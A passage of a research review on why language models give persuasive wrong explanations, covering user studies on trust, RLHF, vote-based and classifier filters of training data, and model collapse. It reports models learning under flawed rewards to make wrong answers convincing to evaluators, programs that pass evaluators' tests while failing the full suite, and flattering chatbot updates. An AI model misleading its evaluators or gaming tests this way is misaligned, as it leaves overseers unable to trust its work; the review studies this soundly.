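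The researchers had prompted GPT-3 to defend the wrong side and selected its better explanations, so the experiment shows how such explanations can affect readers, not how often models write them. The same is true of the much newer experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told several frontier models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory and allowed them to lie. Across four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about the theory, the models could both raise and lower average belief, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective. But arguing against it produced more of the large changes, and a later correction reversed the effect of arguing for it.

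### Longer explanations raise trust without helping readers judge

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The team then calculated

$$\text{AUC} = P(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}})$$

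where the two *C*s are the confidence in a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. Readers of the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out much of what the models could have signalled.

In a second experiment, the team varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version had nine words and gave no reasons. Readers trusted the long explanations most and the bare answers least. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, a difference too small to be meaningful.

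Experts might have done better. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, and when they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time.

Readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared on low-confidence answers. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by selecting the matching cases after the experiment.

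GPT-3.5 wrote many of the explanations in these studies, but later work suggests the same conclusion. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the most direct follow-up, is a user study in which participants could not check the answers. Reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer both made people more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct. Only "dual" explanations, apparently a two-sided format like the one Si and colleagues tested, made people better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

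Explanations can sway people even on questions they could judge from everyday knowledge. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of 200 answers to commonsense questions. Model-written rationales for or against an answer shifted the ratings. Language models rating the same answers were more sensitive to the rationales than people were, which is worrying if developers use models instead of people to judge explanations.

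*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure how persuasive an explanation was, and rarely vary its persuasiveness to see how that affects people's decisions. This makes it hard to say how much harm a given improvement in a model's writing would cause.

### Training on human approval

Chatbot training includes a stage called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters penalise only the errors they notice, this training rewards hiding an error as much as removing it.

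In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to make wrong answers convincing without anyone intending it. They used two models with 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing their two simplest tests. People in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way, using two or three simple tests.

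Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and 10 programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know which version of a model had written each one. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
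|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed the models' accuracy, but people accepted far more of their wrong answers afterwards. Before RLHF, the passage model sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other, the kind of slip that exposed GPT-3.5's errors in the fact-checking study. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more relevant. The programs became harder to read and more often passed the tests people wrote for them. In one case, a program passed every test its evaluator tried, but only 26.8% of the full set. The version from before RLHF had failed the evaluator's tests but passed 58.3% of the full set.

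Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose, but people's tendency to accept wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The reading task probably exaggerates how easy people are to fool. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which is too long to read properly in three minutes, so people had to rely heavily on the argument they were shown.

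Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection, about the training itself, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result. The bugs made the set-up unrealistic and the reward unusually easy for a model to exploit. When Chandna and colleagues fixed the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims.

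This makes the paper much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. The human judgements still show that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, at least when it trains on a badly flawed reward. Chandna and colleagues also don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. But that incentive doesn't establish how often models mislead in practice, and the error rates in the table aren't reliable estimates for commercial chatbots.

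Other evidence for the role of approval is less direct. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that two Llama models became more indifferent to the truth after RLHF. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that human raters tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering. A model can easily win approval by agreeing with a user who already believes that the car averaged 45 km/h.

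### What pretraining contributes

Models gave plausible wrong answers before they had any approval training, so it can't be the whole explanation. On TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions, Lin and colleagues found that the largest GPT-3 gave answers that were both false and informative 42% of the time, compared with 6% for people. They note that these answers are more likely to deceive than vague or irrelevant ones. But they didn't test whether readers believed the answers, and the questions were designed to be hard for GPT-3.

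Wen and colleagues' starting models had no approval training either, only pretraining and fine-tuning on human-written examples. People already accepted 41–47% of their wrong answers about passages and 30% of their wrong programs. The figure for passages is weak evidence of persuasion, since people choosing randomly between two options would accept half.

The two causes probably work together. Suppose a pretrained model answers the car question with 40 half the time and 45 the other half. It explains each answer clearly 60% of the time and confusingly the rest. Readers who can't spot the error approve of 80% of the clear explanations and 40% of the confusing ones, whichever answer they support. If training scales the frequency of each kind of response by its approval rate, clear explanations rise to 75% for both answers. The model is still right half the time, but its wrong answers are more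 convincing.

Suppose instead that the pretraining data contained few clear explanations of the misconception, so that only 20% of the model's explanations for 45 are clear. The same approval training raises that share to 33%. It also raises accuracy from 50% to 57%, because the right answer now tends to come with the better explanation. Approval training makes wrong answers more persuasive in both cases, but it does more damage when the model has learned a good argument for the wrong answer in pretraining. Real reinforcement learning can also lead a model to kinds of answer that were very rare before, which this simple example leaves out.

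The causes are even harder to separate because forum votes are also a form of human approval. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier model that was rewarded based on Stack Exchange upvotes and learned to write longer answers of lower quality. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, length was one of the features that raised readers' confidence.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

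The cleanest test would be to pretrain two copies of the same model on different corpora. One corpus would include highly voted wrong explanations from forums. The other would replace each with a correct explanation of about the same length and writing quality, so that the models differ only in whether the explanations they were trained on were right. Researchers would then give both models the same fine-tuning, just enough to make them answer questions, and apply identical RLHF to a copy of each.

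The same group of readers would judge answers from all four models without knowing which model wrote them, and the main outcome would be the share of wrong answers that readers accept. If the model trained on mistaken explanations gives more convincing wrong answers before RLHF, pretraining is a cause. If both models' wrong answers become more convincing after RLHF, training for approval is a cause. If RLHF widens the gap between the models, the two causes reinforce each other, as in the car example.

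Comparing the models on different mistakes would be misleading, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Wen and colleagues therefore measured acceptance only on questions that both versions got wrong. Requiring all four models to be wrong would leave mostly hard questions, so it would help to add many questions on which a misconception is common. A second control corpus of wrong explanations that got few votes could show whether popular mistakes are especially persuasive or any mistakes would have the same effect.

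Collecting the human judgements would be fairly cheap. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of wrong answers that people accept takes about 390 judgements per model, and somewhat more if each person judges many answers. Pretraining would be expensive because the models must be large enough to write explanations that could persuade someone. Krestnikov's models, which learned only short mathematical solutions, would not be suitable. Researchers could instead continue pretraining an existing open model on the two sets of explanations, although its original training data would already include many mistakes from forums.

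Wen and colleagues varied only the training after pretraining, so their results can't show how much the pretraining data contributed. Nobody seems to have published the full comparison, or the version that needs less compute because it uses an existing model.

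## Do votes and quality filters remove wrong explanations?

Developers can try to keep wrong explanations out of training data by using the votes that readers have already cast or a filter that scores each page automatically. Both methods can improve training data on average, but neither measures whether an explanation is right. A vote shows that a reader approved of an answer, and most filters measure how closely a page resembles some other kind of text, so a well-written misconception can get many votes and a high filter score.

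### What a vote measures

On Stack Exchange sites, an answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and the person who asked the question can mark one answer as accepted. Users need 15 reputation points to upvote an answer but 125 to downvote one (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*), so more people can upvote than downvote. Voters don't have to give a reason, and they might upvote an answer because the code ran, because the explanation was clear, or because it agreed with what they already believed.

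More votes help only if most voters can recognise the right answer. That holds for most questions, but where a misconception is popular, extra votes make the result less reliable. Suppose 11 people vote independently on whether the car averaged 40 or 45 km/h, and each has a 60% chance of choosing 40, the right answer. The majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 voters this rises to 98%. If a common misconception lowers each voter's chance of being right to 40%, the majority is right only 25% of the time with 11 voters and 2% with 101.

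### Accepted answers with insecure code

Fischer and colleagues compared votes on Stack Overflow answers with the security of the code in them. They collected Java code for security tasks, kept the snippets that had near-duplicates elsewhere on the site, and labelled them by hand. Code counted as insecure if, for example, it used a broken encryption method or accepted websites' security certificates without checking them. Of the 1,429 relevant answers, 644 (45%) contained insecure code.

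Among the 536 accepted answers, 239 were insecure, which is also 45%, so acceptance was almost useless as a guide to security. The insecure answers had a higher average score than the secure ones (14 against 5), probably because a few very popular insecure answers pulled up the average. A test that compares ranks instead of averages found no difference (*p* = 0.97). Votes therefore did not favour secure code, though these results don't show that voters preferred insecure code.

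People probably approved of these answers because the code made their error disappear. A programmer whose connection fails with a certificate error can switch off the certificate check in a few lines, but the program will then connect even to an impostor. The largest group of insecure snippets contained 32 near-copies of this kind of code, and askers had accepted 13 of them. Only one of the 32 answers warned against using the code in a real product, and six had a comment that mentioned the vulnerability.

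Unlike a mistaken explanation of the car's speed, most of these answers did what the asker wanted. Some were also reasonable when people voted for them. Several answers from 2008 and 2009 relied on methods that researchers didn't break until 2011 or 2012. The 45% figure comes from duplicated code in one programming language, so it is weak evidence of how often accepted answers are wrong in general.

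Insecure snippets also had slightly more copies than secure ones (3.8 per group against 3.0). Most developers remove duplicate text before training, which would reduce exact copies. But it wouldn't remove paraphrases of the same bad advice, and a model can learn a mistake from many paraphrases.

### What else influences voters

Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, examined 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities. For questions with between 2 and 20 answers, they estimated how well a dozen features predicted which answer a user would vote for or accept. The two best predictors were the answer's position on the page and its share of all the words in the answers. Both became more important as the number of answers grew. Length itself had a slightly negative effect, so users seemed to favour answers that took up more of the page than the other answers,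 rather than long answers in general.

Askers relied on these cues even more than voters did. Voters were also more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, especially when there were many answers. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that people faced with a long page stop evaluating every answer and take shortcuts.

Part of this may have a less worrying explanation. Stack Exchange puts the highest-scoring answers first, so an answer near the top may attract votes because it is good. The study had no separate measure of quality, so it couldn't rule this out. People who vote late, when there are already many answers, may also differ from those who vote early.

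Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025) held quality roughly constant in an experiment with an imitation of Stack Overflow, reported in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts*. They showed 91 people three Python questions with three answers each. All the answers to a question contained working code with the same or very similar results, but the code had blocks of explanatory comments, short comments at the ends of lines, or no comments. Participants rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 7.

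| Comments in the code | Novices | People with at least two years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of explanation | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Short comments within lines | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| None | 4.1 | 4.4 |

Comments make code easier to understand, so these ratings are sensible. They show that people can give quite different ratings to answers that work equally well. But none of the answers was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that comments would get a wrong answer a good rating. Better evidence for that comes from the user studies in which model-written explanations led people to accept wrong answers.

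Neither an answer's position nor a score displayed beside it significantly affected its rating. Participants had only three answers and were told to read them all, so they had little reason to take shortcuts, which may explain the apparent conflict with Burghardt and colleagues. Votes may therefore be more trustworthy on questions with a few answers than on popular questions with many, which are also the ones most people read.

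### Evidence in favour of votes

Votes give some information about which answer the asker accepted. In *ColdRoute*, Sun, Vishnu and colleagues (2018) looked at questions with at least five answers on eight Stack Exchange sites. About 70% of the accepted answers had the highest score, and about 95% were in the top three. Picking an answer at random would match the accepted one at most 20% of the time.

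Some of this agreement must come from voters following the asker. But Burghardt and colleagues found that voters favoured the eventually accepted answer even before the asker accepted it, so part of the agreement seems to be independent. Voters and askers are apparently both responding to something in the answers themselves, which may be correctness, clarity, or a misconception they share.

In the security data, reputation is a somewhat better filter than acceptance. Users earn it mainly from votes on their posts, so it combines many votes across many questions. Of the 208 answers by users with at least 20,000 points, 34% were insecure, compared with 47% of the answers by everyone else. Fischer and colleagues conclude that reputation fails to identify trustworthy users, because the overall difference in reputation between users who posted secure answers and those who posted insecure ones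 was negligible. That conclusion is right for someone deciding whether to trust a single answer. A developer filtering millions of answers might still find a drop from 47% to 34% useful, though the filter would also discard most of the secure answers.

### Turning votes into training scores

Developers can use votes to decide which text to include, or they can train a model to predict them. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, took the second approach. They gave each Stack Exchange answer with *u* upvotes the score

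$$s = \text{round}\bigl(\log_2(1+u)\bigr) + a$$

where *a* is 1 if the asker accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. An answer with a negative vote count got −1. The logarithm makes the first few votes count most. One upvote gives a score of 1, three give 2, and 100 give 7. Acceptance is worth about as much as doubling the number of votes.

The team then paired answers to the same question that had different scores, and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. Suppose the asker accepted the reply that averages the car's speeds to get 45, and it has 30 upvotes, while the reply that gives 40 has three. Their scores are 6 and 2, so the pair trains a model to treat the reply that gives 45 as better.

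Stack Exchange supplied 5.8 million such pairs. Another 1.1 million came from Reddit communities, including r/explainlikeimfive and r/askscience, where the comment with more upvotes counted as the better one. Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism supplied 1.4 million more. In the Wikipedia pairs, the better version is usually more accurate, since vandals often insert false statements.

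These pairs trained a *preference model*, not the language model that answers questions. A preference model can later predict human ratings in RLHF. Training on votes first let it learn specific human judgements from fewer examples. The gains appeared on tests of summaries, everyday common sense and ethical judgements, none of which is a good test of whether a scientific explanation is correct.

Askell and colleagues also found that labelling each answer in a pair simply as good or bad worked better than training on the vote ranking. With 500 pairs of examples from the new task, it improved accuracy by about 5 percentage points. They suspect that a model trained on rankings has to unlearn some of them when the new task ranks things differently, and that a model trained only to compare answers picks up trivial features such as length.

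### When votes are the only signal

Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, tested what a preference model learns from votes alone. They used 905,000 Stack Exchange questions and trained a model with 220 million parameters to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda - [f(x^+) - f(x^-)]\bigr), \qquad \lambda = \log_{10}\frac{\text{votes}(x^+)}{\text{votes}(x^-)}$$

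Here *f* is the model's score, *x*⁺ is the answer with more votes and *x*⁻ is the one with fewer. The loss reaches zero once *x*⁺ scores higher than *x*⁻ by the margin λ. If *x*⁺ has ten times as many votes, that margin is 1, regardless of why people voted for it.

The team then asked human judges to compare pairs of machine-written answers to difficult research questions. The vote-trained model agreed with the judges on only 38.3% of the pairs, while random guessing would give 50%. When the judges compared answers by GPT-4 and ChatGPT, they preferred GPT-4's 94% of the time, but the vote-trained model agreed with them on 28% of these pairs.

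Rosset and colleagues then added other kinds of training pairs. In some, the worse answer belonged to a different question. In others, a language model had altered the facts in a good answer to make it wrong but believable, or had written an answer with irrelevant sources. With all these additions, agreement rose to 66.8%, slightly above GPT-4's 65.4%.

This is strong evidence against using votes alone to judge machine-written text, but weaker evidence against votes in general. Stack Exchange voters compared human answers to the same question, nearly all of them on topic, so their votes couldn't teach a model to recognise irrelevant answers or handle a chatbot's style. The judges also gave their preferences on questions with no single right answer, so agreement with them is closer to another measure of approval than to a measure of truth.

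### A filter trained to recognise explanations

Most web pages have no votes, so developers turn to quality classifiers. In DataComp-LM, Li and colleagues applied one to Common Crawl in these steps:

1. They extracted the text from each page, removed spam and other obvious junk with simple rules, and deleted duplicates.
2. They collected 200,000 positive examples. Half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a largely synthetic set of instructions and responses, and half from r/ExplainLikeImFive. For the Reddit half, they joined each question to its highest-scoring answer, requiring a score of at least 5 and at least three comments on the question. If two answers tied, they took the longer one.
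3. They took 200,000 random web pages as negative examples.
4. They trained fastText, a very simple classifier, to tell the two groups apart from their words and pairs of adjacent words.
5. They scored every page with it and kept the top 10%.

With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, an ideal classifier would give page *x* the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{+}(x)}{p_{+}(x) + p_{-}(x)}$$

where *p*₊ is how likely such a page is among the positive examples and *p*₋ is how likely it is among random web pages. The truth of a page affects its score only if true and false pages use different words. "The average is 40 because the car spends longer at the lower speed" and "the average is 45 because the car covers the same distance at each speed" both look like answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive. Neither looks much like a random web page.

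The filter still worked well by the usual measures. The table compares models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on pages chosen with different positive examples. The first score is an average over 22 tasks, where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. On MMLU, guessing scores 25%.

| Positive examples | Average on 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4% |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 41.0 | 29.2% |
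| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0% |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4% |

The classifier helped more after the team improved the training settings. With those settings, it raised the average from 39.7 to 44.1 and the MMLU score from 25.5% to 38.3%. A stricter cutoff also helped. The average was 41.0 when the team kept the top 10% of pages and 38.7 when it kept the top 20%.

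The classifier trained on Wikipedia chose pages that produced a worse average score than using no classifier at all, even though Wikipedia is surely more accurate than the mixture of Reddit answers and synthetic text used to train the winning filter. This would be very odd if the winning filter worked mainly by finding true statements. More likely, it finds pages that explain things and answer questions, and training on such pages helps a model on question-based tests.

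It is also unclear how much the Reddit votes helped, because the comparison has no classifier trained only on r/ExplainLikeImFive answers and none trained on low-scoring answers from the same community. OpenWebText2, which like OpenWebText relies on Reddit upvotes, gave the lowest average in the table, so upvotes on links seem to be a poor guide to useful training text, at least when a classifier generalises from them.

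The tests would probably miss an increase in misconceptions. A wider set of 53 tasks includes a 219-question task on telling popular misconceptions from the truth, but that task contributes less than 2% of the average.

### Other filters don't check the claims either

Li and colleagues compared several quality filters using models with 1.4 billion parameters. The average score on the 22 tasks was 27.5 without a filter and 30.2 with the fastText classifier. PageRank scores a site by how many other sites link to it and how important those sites are, so it works rather like a vote by website owners. Keeping only the top fifth of pages by PageRank lowered the average to 26.1, and none of the five PageRank bands did better than a random sample from all five.

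The team also asked a language model whether each page was suitable for training, which gave an average of 28.6. The prompt covered structure, useful information and harmful content but not whether the page was correct, so this result doesn't show how well a language model could filter out mistakes if asked to.

Another common method uses *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a small language model. The version in DataComp-LM kept the least surprising pages and scored 29.0. Such filtering could favour misconceptions, because the correct reply of 40 would be more surprising to a model trained on a forum where most replies say 45.

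Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, point out a different weakness, which is that perplexity filters often mistake repetitive noise for valid text. They replaced the language model with a count of how common each token is in the whole corpus. For each document, their filter calculates

$$\mu = \text{mean}\bigl(\log p(x_i)\bigr), \qquad \sigma = \text{standard deviation}\bigl(p(x_i)\bigr)$$

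where *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the frequency of the document's *i*-th token. It then discards documents whose values are far from the median. The idea is that normal writing has a fairly steady mix of common words such as "the" and rarer words such as "president". A list of product names or a page of stray symbols doesn't.

This took about 15 minutes on a corpus of 6 billion tokens, compared with 216 hours of processor time for perplexity. Models trained on the result also had a higher average over 20 benchmarks. But neither μ nor σ depends on word order, so "The average is 40, not 45" and "the average is 45, not 40" get the same score because they contain the same words. So a filter can improve benchmark results even if it can't tell these two sentences apart.

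Seo and colleagues designed their method to remove noise, so it shouldn't be faulted for letting false statements through. But their results mean that a better benchmark score is poor evidence that a filter has removed wrong explanations.

### How a filter can raise the share of wrong explanations

Suppose 300 of 1,000 explanations are wrong. A filter that favours confident, tidy writing keeps 80% of the wrong ones and 60% of the right ones. That leaves 240 wrong and 420 right, so 36% of what remains is wrong, up from 30%. In general, if a share *w* of explanations is wrong, and the filter keeps a fraction *a* of the wrong ones and *b* of the right ones, the new share is

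$$w' = \frac{wa}{wa + (1-w)b}$$

For a given starting share of wrong explanations, the share after filtering depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. A much stricter filter that keeps 12% of the wrong explanations and 9% of the right ones also leaves a share of 36%. Both filters reduce the number of wrong explanations, but developers usually train on a fixed amount of text, so the share determines how many wrong explanations the model is trained on. A second round of selection with the same bias would raise the share to 43%.

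The numbers in this example are invented, but the security study supplies real ones for filters based on acceptance and reputation.

| Answers kept | Insecure answers that pass | Secure answers that pass | Insecure share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 45% |
| Accepted answers | 37% | 38% | 45% |
| Answers by users with at least 20,000 reputation | 11% | 17% | 34% |

Keeping only accepted answers discards over 60% of the answers but doesn't change the share that are insecure. Neither filter increases that share, so these data don't support the pessimistic assumption in the invented example. Quality classifiers might do better, because many wrong pages are also badly written.

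A filter could lower the overall error rate but raise the share of polished misconceptions, the kind of error that did more damage in Krestnikov's small models. Suppose that of 1,000 explanations, 700 are right, 200 are sloppy and wrong, and 100 are polished misconceptions. The filter keeps 60% of the right ones (420), 20% of the sloppy ones (40) and 90% of the polished ones (90). The overall share of wrong explanations falls from 30% to 24%, and scores on any benchmark would probably improve. But the share of polished misconceptions rises from 10% to 16%.

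Measuring this for a real filter would take fairly little work, since it requires no pretraining. Researchers could run an existing classifier on a few thousand explanations that experts had marked as right, carelessly wrong, or wrong because of a common misconception, and then compare the three pass rates. For a filter meant to remove mistakes, those rates would be more informative than another benchmark average.

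## What happens when models learn from earlier models' explanations?

Explanations that pass a filter can influence more than one model. Suppose a student asks a chatbot about the car, gets 45 km/h with a tidy explanation, and posts it on a forum. Readers upvote it, a crawler collects the page, and a developer trains the next model on it. That model then answers other students, some of whom post its answers. The next model may belong to a different company, so developers can affect each other's models without intending to. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies this situation.

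Most research on models that learn from earlier models' output assumes that each model trains on a random sample of that output. Under this assumption, the best-known danger is that the output becomes less varied. But on a forum, people choose which explanations to post and upvote, which can make a persuasive mistake more common with each round of training.

### How rare explanations disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines *model collapse* as a degenerative process in which each generation of models produces output that pollutes the next generation's training data. Early on, the models lose information about rare cases. Later, their output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

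The main cause is sampling. Suppose a forum has 100 replies to the car question, and only one explains the answer with a graph of distance against time. A model that matches the forum's frequencies exactly gives the graph a probability of 1%. The next model trains on 100 replies written by the first. The chance that none of them uses the graph is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the second model gives the graph a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. If some replies do use it, there is a similar risk of losing it in the next round. After five rounds, there is about a 73% chance that the graph has disappeared.

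Common answers last much longer. If 60 replies give the answer 45 and the other 40 give the answer 40, it would take about 135 rounds on average for one answer to disappear. An answer's chance of being the last one left equals its original share, so 45 would remain 60% of the time. Random resampling therefore has no bias towards errors. It is likely to eliminate any rare explanation, whether correct or mistaken.

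Real models can also add errors, because they may be unable to represent the data exactly or may learn it imperfectly. Shumailov and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated this. Later models were worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. When the team kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

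In an example from the paper's supplement, the prompt is about medieval church towers, and the ninth-generation model responds with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But the model trained on real text was already unreliable, dating an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. A model this weak can show how variety disappears, but it is a poor guide to how a capable model's explanations would change.

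### Does it help to keep the original text?

New web pages mostly add to old ones rather than replace them. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pretrained successive generations of models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories, either replacing the earlier stories with each generation's output or adding the output to them. The models' loss on the original kind of story rose with each round when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when the stories accumulated. Performance still got worse, though more slowly, when the synthetic dataset grew but the original stories were left out.

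The team also worked out the error for linear regression, which fits a straight-line rule to noisy data. Suppose that every round produces *T* examples with *d* input variables and noise of variance σ². After *n* rounds, the errors are

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

When each round's data replace the earlier data, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so after ten rounds the error is 10 times what it was after the first. When the data accumulate, the data from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the total when they arrive, so their noise adds 1/*i*² as much squared error as the first round's did. The total error is then 1.55 times the first round's after ten rounds, and it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first round's.

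This is good evidence against the most alarming predictions, but not much evidence about misconceptions, because "error" here means distance from the original data, whether or not those data are true. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories that served as real data in the language experiment. If the original human replies mostly give 45 as the answer, keeping them helps preserve that answer. The noise in the regression is also independent in each round, so it partly averages out, as random slips would, but a misconception that every generation shares would not average out.

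### Why researchers disagree about collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They also studied regression, but their synthetic data follow a consistently different rule from the real data. With a large enough dataset, the extra error from a synthetic share *p* is approximately

$$\zeta \approx p^2\, \text{tr}\,\Delta$$

where tr Δ measures how far apart the two rules are. Adding more data doesn't remove this error if the synthetic share stays the same, and the team found that even 1% of synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving performance.

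The word "strong" means that this error is persistent, not that it is large. Because *p* is squared, a 10% synthetic share causes only 1% of the extra error that wholly synthetic data would, and a 1% share causes 0.01%. These small errors matter once a model is otherwise good enough for them to limit its performance.

The result is relevant to mistaken rationales because the proof doesn't depend on who wrote the data. Dohmatob and colleagues call training data synthetic if its distribution differs from the test data's, so forum posts by people who average speeds would qualify. However, the formula shouldn't be used to predict how often a language model would answer 45, because a language model can learn both rules and use context to choose between them, while linear regression has to fit one rule to everything. The team's experiments with GPT-2 on simple stories supported the theory but did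 not test explanations.

Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

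Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely while real data remain available, but that models will lose some rare material, and nobody knows how much or how fast. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation paper, so this conclusion isn't independent, but it fits the evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the time to total collapse grows with the amount and variety of data, and that for the whole web it could take trillions of models. That calculation is less reassuring for a question with only a handful of good explanations, as the example of the graph shows.

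None of the eight definitions measures whether the text is true. The closest is the appearance of "hallucinated" data, meaning output that the original data would not contain. This definition leaves out common human misconceptions because the original data would contain them.

### Can one outside example prevent collapse?

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025 preprint; published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026) attracted attention because it suggests that a tiny amount of outside data can prevent collapse. The paper studied exponential families, a large class of simple statistical models that includes coin flips and the bell curve. In each round, the researchers fitted a model to many samples from its predecessor and *m* outside observations. The standard fitting method led to collapse when *m* was zero, but a single outside observation per round could prevent it, however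 many samples came from the model.

If collapse doesn't occur, the model's parameters keep changing, but the probability of finding them at any value θ settles at

$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-2m\,D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)}$$

The divergence *D* measures how far the model's distribution is from *q*, the source of the outside data. The model tends to stay closer to *q* when each round includes more outside data.

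Suppose the model gives only two answers to the car question, 45 and 40, and 60% of outside replies give 45. With one outside reply per round, the formula implies that the model's share of 45s varies around 60% with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With 100 per round, the standard deviation falls to about 3.5 points. One outside reply per round prevents permanent collapse here but does very little to keep the model accurate.

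King's College London's announcement, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), stated that one data point could prevent collapse "in all cases" and suggested that the work might avert growing numbers of hallucinations. The preprint, however, notes that the benefit depends on the model and the outside data, and that large neural networks work in a very different regime. The outside data also don't have to be true, and in the example they keep 45 in circulation.

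*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the share of synthetic data developers can safely mix with real data depends on the task. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, reports that earlier language-model research found a divergence between fluency and factual accuracy, so text may still read well after it has become less accurate.

### When people choose which answers survive

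Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied the case closest to a forum. A model produces several candidates, a person picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. Each candidate *x* has a reward *r*(*x*), which represents how much people like it, and a person's chance of picking it is proportional to *e* to the power of that reward. If people choose from a very large number of candidates, the model's probabilities change in each round according to

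$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_t}\left[e^{r(y)}\right]}$$

The denominator is the average of the same quantity over the model's current output, so anything people like more than average becomes more common. Truth affects the result only if it affects what people pick. If each new model trains only on the picks, the models eventually produce only the outputs with the highest reward.

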